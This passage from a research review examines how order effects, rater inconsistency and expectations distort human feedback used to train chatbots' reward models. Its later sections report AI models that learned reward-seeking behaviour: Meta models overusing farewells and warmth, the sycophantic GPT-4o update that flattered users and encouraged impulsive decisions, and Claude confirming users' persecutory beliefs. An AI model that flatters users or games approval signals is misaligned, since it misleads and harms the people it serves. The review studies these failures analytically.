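The first items in a batch can influence the whole batch, but the most recent item may have a separate effect. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this second effect in existing datasets. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label, controlling for the expert answer or, where none existed, the average of many workers' labels. If order has no influence, the coefficient on the previous label should be zero.

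Two of the datasets contain binary labels. In one, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, in batches of 20. In the other, they decided which of two events happened first, in batches of 10. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the coefficients were −0.169 and −0.567, so workers tended to alternate between labels. A coefficient of −0.567 means that a worker who would otherwise label an item "true" half the time has a 57% chance of doing so after a "false" and a 43% chance after a "true". For −0.169, the figures are 52% and 48%.

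The effect was not statistically significant when Mathur and colleagues included all workers, and for the event task the coefficient was even positive (0.198). Some workers gave every item in a batch the same label, which hides any tendency to alternate. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, found that some people in the same two datasets labelled many items and were right only about half the time, another sign of careless work. A developer who checks for order effects before removing such workers could easily miss the effects.

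A third dataset showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations preserved the meaning of a sentence, and their scores moved towards the previous score. Among reliable workers, the coefficient on the previous score was only 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the translation's own average score. Among workers whose scores had failed a quality check, it was 0.19. Workers may have used the previous score as an anchor. They could not have just left the slider at that score, because it always started in the middle.

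Translations that followed a high-quality translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-quality one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all of them rated the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues think this bias could change a ranking of translation systems if one system's output always followed bad translations. The systems appeared in random order in their data, so they expect the rankings to be sound, but the scores of individual translations remain biased.

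In a fourth dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Reliable workers showed no significant order effect. The researchers suggest this could be because workers made six other ratings between one rating of an emotion, such as anger, and the next rating of the same emotion.

The binary labels moved away from the previous label, while the slider scores moved towards it. The response format may explain this difference, which would be relevant to thumbs ratings because they are binary. But the tasks also differed in subject, batch length and difficulty, so researchers would have to collect both kinds of label for the same items to find out whether the format was the cause.

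### Hate speech and subjectivity

The order of the questions about a single item can also affect its labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. With the questions on separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when the offensive language question came first.

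*Annotation Sensitivity* calls the last result the converse of the one before, which would make more sense if the final two numbers were swapped. Either way, annotators found hate speech in at least seven percentage points fewer tweets when the hate speech question came second. One possible reason is that someone who has already marked a tweet as offensive sees less need to also mark it as hateful. The effect doesn't depend on the previous tweet, so shuffling the tweets would not prevent it. A chatbot company that asks annotators whether an answer is harmful and then whether it is helpful could run into the same problem.

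Annotators are sometimes aware of order effects. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three paid annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. In an interview, one annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next texts as more objective than they would have after objective ones.

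The annotator's description is a recollection rather than a measured effect. It fits contrast but also the gambler's fallacy, since the annotator may have felt that an objective text was due. Choosing texts that are hard to score also lowers the two correlations, because people are least consistent on them.

### Telling the causes apart

At least four processes could change a worker's labels over the course of a batch, and each predicts a different pattern:

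| Process | What matters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The last item or two | The effect changes direction when the preceding item does, and weakens after a break |
| Calibration to the range | All items so far, especially the best and worst | Scores spread out and then settle |
| Learning the guidelines | Practice | Errors fall whatever the earlier items were |
| Fatigue | Time spent working | Errors rise late in the batch and fall after a break |

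Contrast alone would not easily explain scores that keep spreading out in the circle experiment. Contrast should lower the smallest circle's score when it appears second, and by about the same amount when it appears third, fourth or fifth, because every other circle is larger. Under the formula for rank so far, its score keeps falling the later it appears, from 0.50 in first position to 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because five circles take little time to judge, and tired workers should become worse at telling them apart.

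In the review experiments, workers got as much practice from three random reviews as from three chosen ones, so the drop in error from 0.54 with random reviews to 0.47 with chosen ones came from which reviews they saw. The drop from 0.58 to 0.54 could reflect either practice or a better sense of the range.

The translation data are also evidence against fatigue, which would presumably make workers rely more on their previous score as a batch went on. Among reliable workers, the influence of the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues attribute this drop to workers getting used to the task and settling on a scale.

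In the basic test for order effects, everyone judges the same target items after a good, poor or mixed opening set. This test could separate most of these processes if each worker got the target items in a new random order. A difference between the groups that lasted through many target items would indicate calibration to the range, whereas contrast with the opening set should disappear after an item or two. Giving half the workers a break would test for fatigue. Showing some workers the best and worst items in advance would reduce the need to learn the range but leave contrast in place.

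### Training on the labels

None of the studies described here trained a classifier on labels that differed only in the order of the items, so they provide no direct evidence of what order effects do to a trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* comes closest. It reports that the way researchers collect training data affects model performance, but it varied the labelling screens, not the order of the tweets. Toker and colleagues measured errors in the labels but did not train a sentiment model on them. Mathur and colleagues warn that biased scores for individual translations are a poor basis for training automatic metrics, which score translations much as a reward model scores answers, but they did not train a metric themselves.

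The likely damage depends on how the developer orders the items. Giving each worker a separate random order turns the effects of neighbouring items mostly into noise, as Mathur and colleagues point out. Even if all workers share one order, a classifier trained on thousands of items could average over the errors, provided that an item's text doesn't predict what its neighbours are like. But if batches always show a new model's answers right after an old model's weaker ones, the new model's style predicts the error. The classifier would then learn to overrate that style if the workers' judgments show contrast, or underrate it if they show assimilation.

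## Repeated ratings and raters' expectations in language-model feedback

Few of the experiments so far involved chatbot answers. The simplest way to test whether people judge AI outputs consistently is to have the same person rate the same output twice. If the ratings differ, the output's quality can't be the reason, but a moving threshold is only one of several possible explanations.

### One person, two scores

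In two datasets with 100-point scales, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's share was 56.4%, so a few people with many consistent pairs may have pulled the overall share down. The 19.9% is a poor measure of how often people change their minds about the same text. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different replies, and one may have been better. The reported average difference of 23.7 points is also puzzling, because if four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining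 fifth would have to differ by more than 58 on average.

The researchers then kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. That left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
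| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The annotator has a real view that is still forming | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 |

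Because the researchers chose these cases for their different scores, we can't tell how often an exact repeat gets a different score. The categories also rest on only 44 cases. Even if all were independent, the true share of non-attitudes could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, and the person who rated the greeting three times may account for three of the cases.

The researchers assigned the categories by reading the texts, without interviewing the annotators. They coded each case on five criteria, including the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They report that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but the coding partly guarantees this result.

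None of the five criteria covers what the annotator expected or had just seen. The annotator who gave a cheerful greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 may have been reacting to a changing reference point, since the greeting might look empty after several detailed replies and good after a rude one. The annotator may just as well have had no idea what score a greeting deserves.

### When a swing changes a thumb

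A large change in score doesn't always change a thumbs rating. Suppose an annotator gives a thumbs-up to any reply they would score above a fixed threshold. The examples from PRISM would then get these labels:

| Reply | Scores | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 10, 50, 100 | Down, down, up | Down, down, up |
| Neutral reply about Kanye | 87, 54 | Up, up | Up, down |
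| Agreement about insurrections | 63, 85 | Up, up | Down, up |
| Repeated prompt | 47, 1 | Down, down | Down, down |

The 46-point swing in the last row doesn't change the label, while a swing from 68 to 72 would flip a label at a threshold of 70. If thresholds were spread evenly over the scale, a 35-point swing would flip 35% of labels. That figure isn't an estimate for ordinary feedback, because the cases were chosen for their large swings.

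Converting scores to thumbs could also exaggerate the instability. People using a 100-point scale have to decide how many points a greeting is worth, and they may decide differently each time. If they had only two buttons, they might press thumbs-up every time.

### Two wordings of the same request

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded prompts. Their 673 pairs of ratings came from 100 annotators but covered only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of the seven to be equivalent in meaning. Among the 281 pairs of ratings for those three, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, so the two requests would get opposite harmful/harmless labels at almost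 any threshold.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was worse, and 7.9% of the ratings had the order wrong by more than 15 points. The prompts in these pairs often differed more in wording, so the results are less informative about thresholds than an exact repeat would be. An annotator who misses the danger in one technical phrase has misjudged the request but may still be applying the same standard.

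The more inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm scores. Those above the median for inconsistency scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than those below it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments and is therefore not just random noise.

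The limit at the top of the scale could explain at least part of this. Someone who scores every request between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, whereas someone who uses the whole scale can. Strict annotators would then look consistent, and removing the inconsistent annotators would mostly remove the lenient ones. To isolate the effect of inconsistency, a researcher could compare annotators with the same average score. The 18.6% still shows that the choice of annotators can change many labels. Whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model is an open question, as the researchers acknowledge.

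### Repeated choices between answers

A more direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that use personal information about them. Participants saw two answers to one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

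Participants could also call the answers about the same, so random choices would have matched less than half the time. If ties were as common as in the full study (18%), random choices would have matched about 41% of the time. People were clearly more consistent than chance, though the 68% is imprecise with only ten people. The difference between strong and weak preferences is in the expected direction but could be a coincidence in a sample this small.

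These changes of mind can't come from a threshold that applies equally to both answers, because it cancels out in a comparison. People may have noticed different things on the second reading, or weighed the same things differently. This kind of instability would also affect a thumbs rating, as would any movement of the threshold.

Some judgments of AI text are much steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, though, and a one-point change could still cross a yes-or-no threshold.

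Participants in Wu's experiment didn't notice 91% of the secret swaps of their choices, but this is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it may seem. The experiment tested whether people noticed that they were defending an answer they hadn't chosen, not whether they would choose the same answer again. Some participants who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have kept their preference without noticing that the text had changed.

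### Unstable answers as weak preferences

Variable answers can still reveal a weak preference on average. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts leans towards A, and a reward model trained on many such choices will learn a modest gap of about 1.1 in log-odds.

The three-day retest is compatible with this view. If a person picks their favourite with probability p each time, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, a match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, so people who change their choice about a third of the time could still have a fairly clear preference. Likewise, if a given person has a 90% chance of giving an answer a thumbs-up, two independent ratings by that person would differ 18% of the time.

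Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reading of constructed preferences is often right and that training on them can be defensible. But they object that the usual models of noisy choice don't distinguish these preferences from non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference to reveal, or from systematic variation, where answers depend on a feature the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of presentation.

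Non-attitudes waste labels in pairwise comparisons but do little harm if people without a preference choose at random. Each answer then wins half the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of zero between them, which is correct for people who don't care. Thumbs ratings are more vulnerable, because people without an opinion might press thumbs-up out of politeness. The reward model would then score bland replies above answers that people had examined critically.

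Systematic variation is the stronger objection. Suppose people prefer A in 90% of contexts of one kind and 30% of contexts of another. If both kinds are equally common in use, A should win 60% of the time. But if the annotation tool creates only the second kind, A wins 30% of the time, and the reward model learns the wrong order no matter how many labels the company buys. The defence of weak preferences therefore works only if annotation contexts resemble those in which people use the chatbot.

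Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the annotators were not simply careless, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompts. This makes general carelessness unlikely as a full explanation, but a careful person may still pay little attention to a greeting.

Wu's experiments give some idea of how much unstable labels matter. Wu trained reward models on a public set of pairwise comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Randomly swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved with 16% of the labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

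The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences left the signal largely intact, but swapping the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. People are probably least consistent on these close pairs. Wu's test is harsher than real inconsistency, though, because even someone who chooses at random gets only about half of the close pairs wrong.

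### Beliefs about a system's ability

Repeated ratings can show that a judgment changed, but explaining why requires an experiment. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on expectations, which involved self-driving cars. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, they tested whether people's beliefs about a system's ability change the preferences they give for training it.

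They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster style that could go badly wrong if the car made a mistake, and the other showed a slower, more cautious style.

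After attention checks and a random trim to equalise the groups, each group had 46 people. For each person, the researchers averaged only the answers the person felt extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

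The way the data were selected weakens this result somewhat. Participants took the checks after watching the videos, and the checks removed 113 of the 259. The videos could also have changed how confident people felt, and therefore which of their answers counted. Random assignment doesn't protect against differences that arise this way.

The experiment also doesn't show that people judged the clips against a reference point. Dandekar and colleagues assume that people value a clip partly by what they think the car would do next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result and future rewards count in full, their formula for the value of a clip reduces to:

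value = reward during the clip + expected reward afterwards − expected reward from the start

The last term acts as a reference point because it is what the viewer expected before the clip began. But if both clips start from the same situation, this term cancels out, leaving only the viewer's forecast of what will happen. A viewer who thinks the car drives poorly expects the fast style to end in a crash and prefers the slow one.

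With thumbs ratings, the two explanations could predict opposite results. Suppose we tell people that a chatbot is unreliable and show them a decent answer. If they judge it against a low expectation, they should be more likely to give a thumbs-up. If they use the warning to forecast the chatbot's mistakes, they may distrust the answer and give a thumbs-down. The driving experiment supports forecasting, but we don't know which effect would be stronger for thumbs ratings.

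A labeller's wrong beliefs about an agent can worsen its performance even if the labels faithfully reflect those beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues used artificial labels to train simulated agents to cross a grid with two cliffs. An agent that never made random moves scored 7.9 on average when the labeller knew this and 3.5 when the labeller thought half of its moves were random. An agent that made random moves half the time averaged −7.4 when the labeller knew this and −8.5 when the labeller thought it made none.

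### Proposed effects of the rater's state

A rater's standards might also change with mood or stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They provide a hypothesis, a mathematical argument and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters. Most of the public evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderators, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

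Their argument starts from an average over all labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, who are d more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall rate of choosing that kind rises by f × d. With f = 20% and d = 15 percentage points, both invented for illustration, the rate rises by 3 points. If two answers would otherwise be tied, this increase creates a gap of 0.12 in the learned rewards. Under the formula from Ethayarajh and colleagues, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 1.3 at β = 0.5 and by 3.3 at β = 0.1.

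Collecting more labels would not reduce this bias, and correlation between raters would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters.

This argument shows that a bias of a given size would survive training, but not that the bias exists. Strain that only makes raters irritable could lead them to give more thumbs-down, but it would affect pairwise labels only if it changed which kind of answer they prefer.

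Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to disturbing content, but testing it requires private company records. Their planned pilot would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of a public model on 200 prompts. It could show that the measurements work, but they say it couldn't trace any differences in style to the raters' state.

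### Ratings that contradict rankings

The format of the question can also change which answer people seem to prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports two kinds of human feedback on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Some crowdworkers scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers together and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scored answer was also the one people picked.

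The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which is the source of the widely quoted 60% disagreement. Most conflicts were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of pairs. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both had a winner.

A different group of 13 people used each format, so some of the conflict between ratings and rankings must be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement for rankings by comparing one worker's choice with the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. The same rule gives 40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings, which is almost the same.

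The format may therefore matter much less than the 60% suggests, though it could still have some effect. The comparison between formats used the combined judgments of three workers on each side, which are less noisy than one worker's choice, so agreement should have been higher than 62.7% if the format made no difference.

A further test kept the 1-to-7 scale but had raters score both answers together. The winners differed from those under separate scoring in 58% of 500 comparisons, so switching from scores to choices can't be the only cause of the conflict. As with the music dictionaries, seeing two options together may change which qualities people notice.

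The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, selection by rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and selection by ratings by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for rankings and 5 for ratings.

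In a more recent study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts agreed more with one another when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. This fits the idea that people apply different standards when they score one item at a time, although it could also mean that they use the numbers differently.

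Raters can agree on a comparison because they all notice the same trivial difference, so greater agreement doesn't make comparisons more valid. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that comparisons amplified subtle and often unimportant differences such as tone.

### When reference dependence is an error

Whether a moving reference point makes a label wrong depends on what the annotator's judgment is for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or the public's preferences, or, as representatives of the public, have the authority to decide how a system should behave.

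These roles suggest different answers about reference points:

| Role | What the label should reflect | Is a moving threshold an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have said | Yes, unless the designers' standard has moved too |
| Evidence about facts | An independent standard, such as truth | Yes |
| Evidence about preferences | What the public thinks | Only if annotators' reference points differ from the public's |
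| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Not if the group has chosen to raise or lower its standard |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If such an annotator rejects a decent answer because the last five were excellent, but the researchers would have accepted it, the label is wrong. The researchers can detect the error by comparing the annotator's label with their own.

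The same rejection could be correct as evidence about users' preferences. If most users have got used to excellent answers, a decent one will disappoint them, which a developer needs to know to predict their satisfaction. For the label to help with that, the annotator's reference point must resemble the users'. If it doesn't, perhaps because the annotator has just judged 60 answers in a row, the label would be a poor estimate of users' reactions even though it accurately records the annotator's.

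Authority is the hardest case. A representative group can reasonably demand more of chatbots as they improve, much as a legislature can tighten a safety standard. But if the group's verdict depends on which answer the annotation tool showed first, the company has partly determined that verdict through the tool's layout. This compromises the group's independence from designers, which is the source of its authority on Coyne's account.

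Many instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne notes that an annotator told to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A company could then treat a shift in an annotator's threshold as an error in labels for factual accuracy but as information in labels for satisfaction.

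### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people give the same chatbot answer a thumbs rating twice, changed what people expected from a chatbot before they rated it, or estimated λ from thumbs ratings.

Researchers could easily test whether expectations affect ratings by telling half the raters that the answers came from a leading chatbot and the other half that they came from an early prototype, then showing everyone the same answers. If about half the answers normally get a thumbs-up and each person rates one, detecting a difference of 8 percentage points with 80% power would take roughly 600 people per group. Asking raters afterwards how good they had expected the answer to be would show whether the descriptions had changed their expectations.

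## User reactions in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots could do this experiment on their own users, but their published work so far mostly concerns clicks made during ordinary use. These clicks are far more numerous than any laboratory could collect, and they come from people who actually wanted an answer. However, users choose what to rate, and companies rarely know what users expected, so most patterns in the clicks have more than one possible explanation.

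### Hearts at Meta

At Meta, where about one message in a thousand gets a heart, Han and colleagues used past hearts to predict how users would react to new models. They trained a reward model on the hearts and used it to score ten chatbot versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried it. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful to a developer deciding which version to release.

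Meta had not trained those ten versions to win hearts. In the next test, it randomly assigned users to one of three models that differed only in how much weight the heart reward had in training. Each model answered about a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
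| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

Because Meta assigned users at random, the three groups should have started with the same expectations on average, so differences in expectations can't explain the 28% gain. But the gain may not last. If users get used to a chatbot that pleases them more, their reference point should rise and they should give fewer hearts again, which a short test would miss.

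The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from false answers, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and they fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues describe the larger drop as 16%, but the percentage means little because such scores have no natural zero.

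The models also learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without hearts, and they overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, the model with the most weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often heart the last message of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message.

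The farewells explain little of the gain, however. If "bye" doubles a message's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of messages instead of 0.72% would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A moving threshold isn't needed to explain any of these results, since people who always liked warm messages and always clicked when saying goodbye would have produced the same data.

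### Clicks and returning users

A heart might be no more than a polite habit. To check, Han and colleagues tested whether people's reactions on their first day with Meta AI predicted whether they would still be active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for several other differences between users, such as how many prompts people sent on the first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of each reaction went with these changes in the odds of returning:

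| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

If 30% of users normally return, the thumbs-up figure means that about 31% return when the thumbs-up rate is 10 points higher, and the thumbs-down figure means that 28.5% return when the thumbs-down rate is 10 points higher. These differences are small, but they are the best evidence that clicks carry real information, because returning takes time and does not depend on how someone uses the buttons.

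Thumbs-up ratings may reflect users' expectations as much as the quality of the answers. Someone who expects little of a chatbot may press thumbs-up and come back the next week, while someone who expects more may do neither after reading the same answers. A developer can predict which users will return without separating expectations from answer quality, but needs to separate them to learn which answers are good.

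*CharacterFlywheel*, which covers Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, provides some evidence that thumbs also reflect the answers. In a small study, a model that predicted thumbs-up ranked versions of the chatbot in much the same order as a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons. This agreement is hard to explain by thresholds alone, because a threshold that applies equally to two answers cancels out when they are compared.

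However, two measures can agree and both be wrong. The scores from both models rose from version 7 to version 12, but version 12 failed with users. In a week-long test against the previous version, the share of people who used the chatbot barely changed (+0.05%), and active users used it 2.9% less.

### Thumbs within a conversation

*CharacterFlywheel* concluded that models of users' clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between tasks, and reward models give too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. Users also often leave a chatbot's clarifying question unrated and then rate the final answer, and they tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.

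The four patterns fit a moving threshold to different degrees:

| Pattern | Explanation with a fixed threshold | Could a moving threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions go unrewarded | People wait until they have what they asked for | Unlikely, because not clicking isn't a low rating |
| Thumbs-up cluster at the end | People react when they say goodbye | Partly, if gratitude for the whole conversation makes them lenient about its last message |
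| Ratios differ by use | The chatbot is better at some tasks, or some users click more | Partly, if people expect more in some tasks |
| Earlier mood predicts the rating | A chatbot that did well earlier is likely to do well again | Yes, if a good mood makes people lenient |

ChatGPT's ratings also vary by use. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, as quoted by National Review, messages that ask for information or advice consistently get better ratings from users. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at doing tasks, or users may notice failing code more easily than bad advice.

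The user's mood from earlier turns is the best candidate for what shifts the threshold for a thumbs-up. If satisfied users are more likely to approve the next answer whatever its quality, the threshold falls after good answers. This would be assimilation, the opposite of the contrast in the spreadsheet example. But a good mood could also reflect a lenient user or a topic the chatbot handles well. A company could separate these explanations by randomly giving some users a worse answer early in a conversation, then comparing how the two groups rate the same final answer.

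Failing to reward clarifying questions does harm, even though it doesn't involve a threshold. Meta trains its character chatbots on one reply at a time, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it leads to. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives a higher score to a long answer that guesses what the user meant than to a short question that would have made it clear.

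Habits that seem to come from feedback can also have another source. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. There is stronger evidence that the weight on hearts affected how often the models said "bye", since the models in that test differed only in that weight and said "bye" more often as it increased.

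The team used predicted thumbs-up only as an extra score for choosing training examples from several candidate replies. They also stopped over-optimising any reward model's score. Before version 12 failed, the preference model had favoured that version's replies over the previous version's on 70.7% of real users' prompts, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Since the preference model learned from comparisons, the failure shows a danger of optimising any learned reward, not just one trained on thumbs.

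### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It did not publish results for a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal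 contributed.

Even if they contributed a lot, that would not show reference dependence. Suppose that agreeing with users makes an answer seem half a point better to them. In the earlier formula with k = 2, an answer exactly at the threshold then gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to favour agreement, although no user's threshold has moved. A developer who corrected perfectly for reference points would still get a sycophantic model, because users reward agreement itself. To show reference dependence, OpenAI would have to find that users with different expectations rated the same flattering answer differently.

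In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A moving reference point could explain such a change, because compliments might please people at first and then become what they expect. But people might also tire of flattery because they realise it is insincere, or because they act on bad advice and regret it.

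OpenAI's tests before release were inconclusive. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. After the release, OpenAI spent two days reviewing usage and feedback, and decided that something was wrong. It did not say whether the share of thumbs-up ratings had fallen. If that share stayed high while users complained elsewhere, thumbs ratings reflect something different from users' considered opinions. If it fell within days, the reason could be either habituation or closer scrutiny.

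### Approval and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence that users approve of answers that may harm them. The study analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. An automatic classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and in others it wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner.

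The conversations that the classifier flagged had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. When there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, the share of thumbs-up was above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted on Claude's words or judgments in a way that seemed out of line with their own values. Users who had acted this way often expressed regret in the same conversation, while those who had adopted a false belief may never have noticed a problem.

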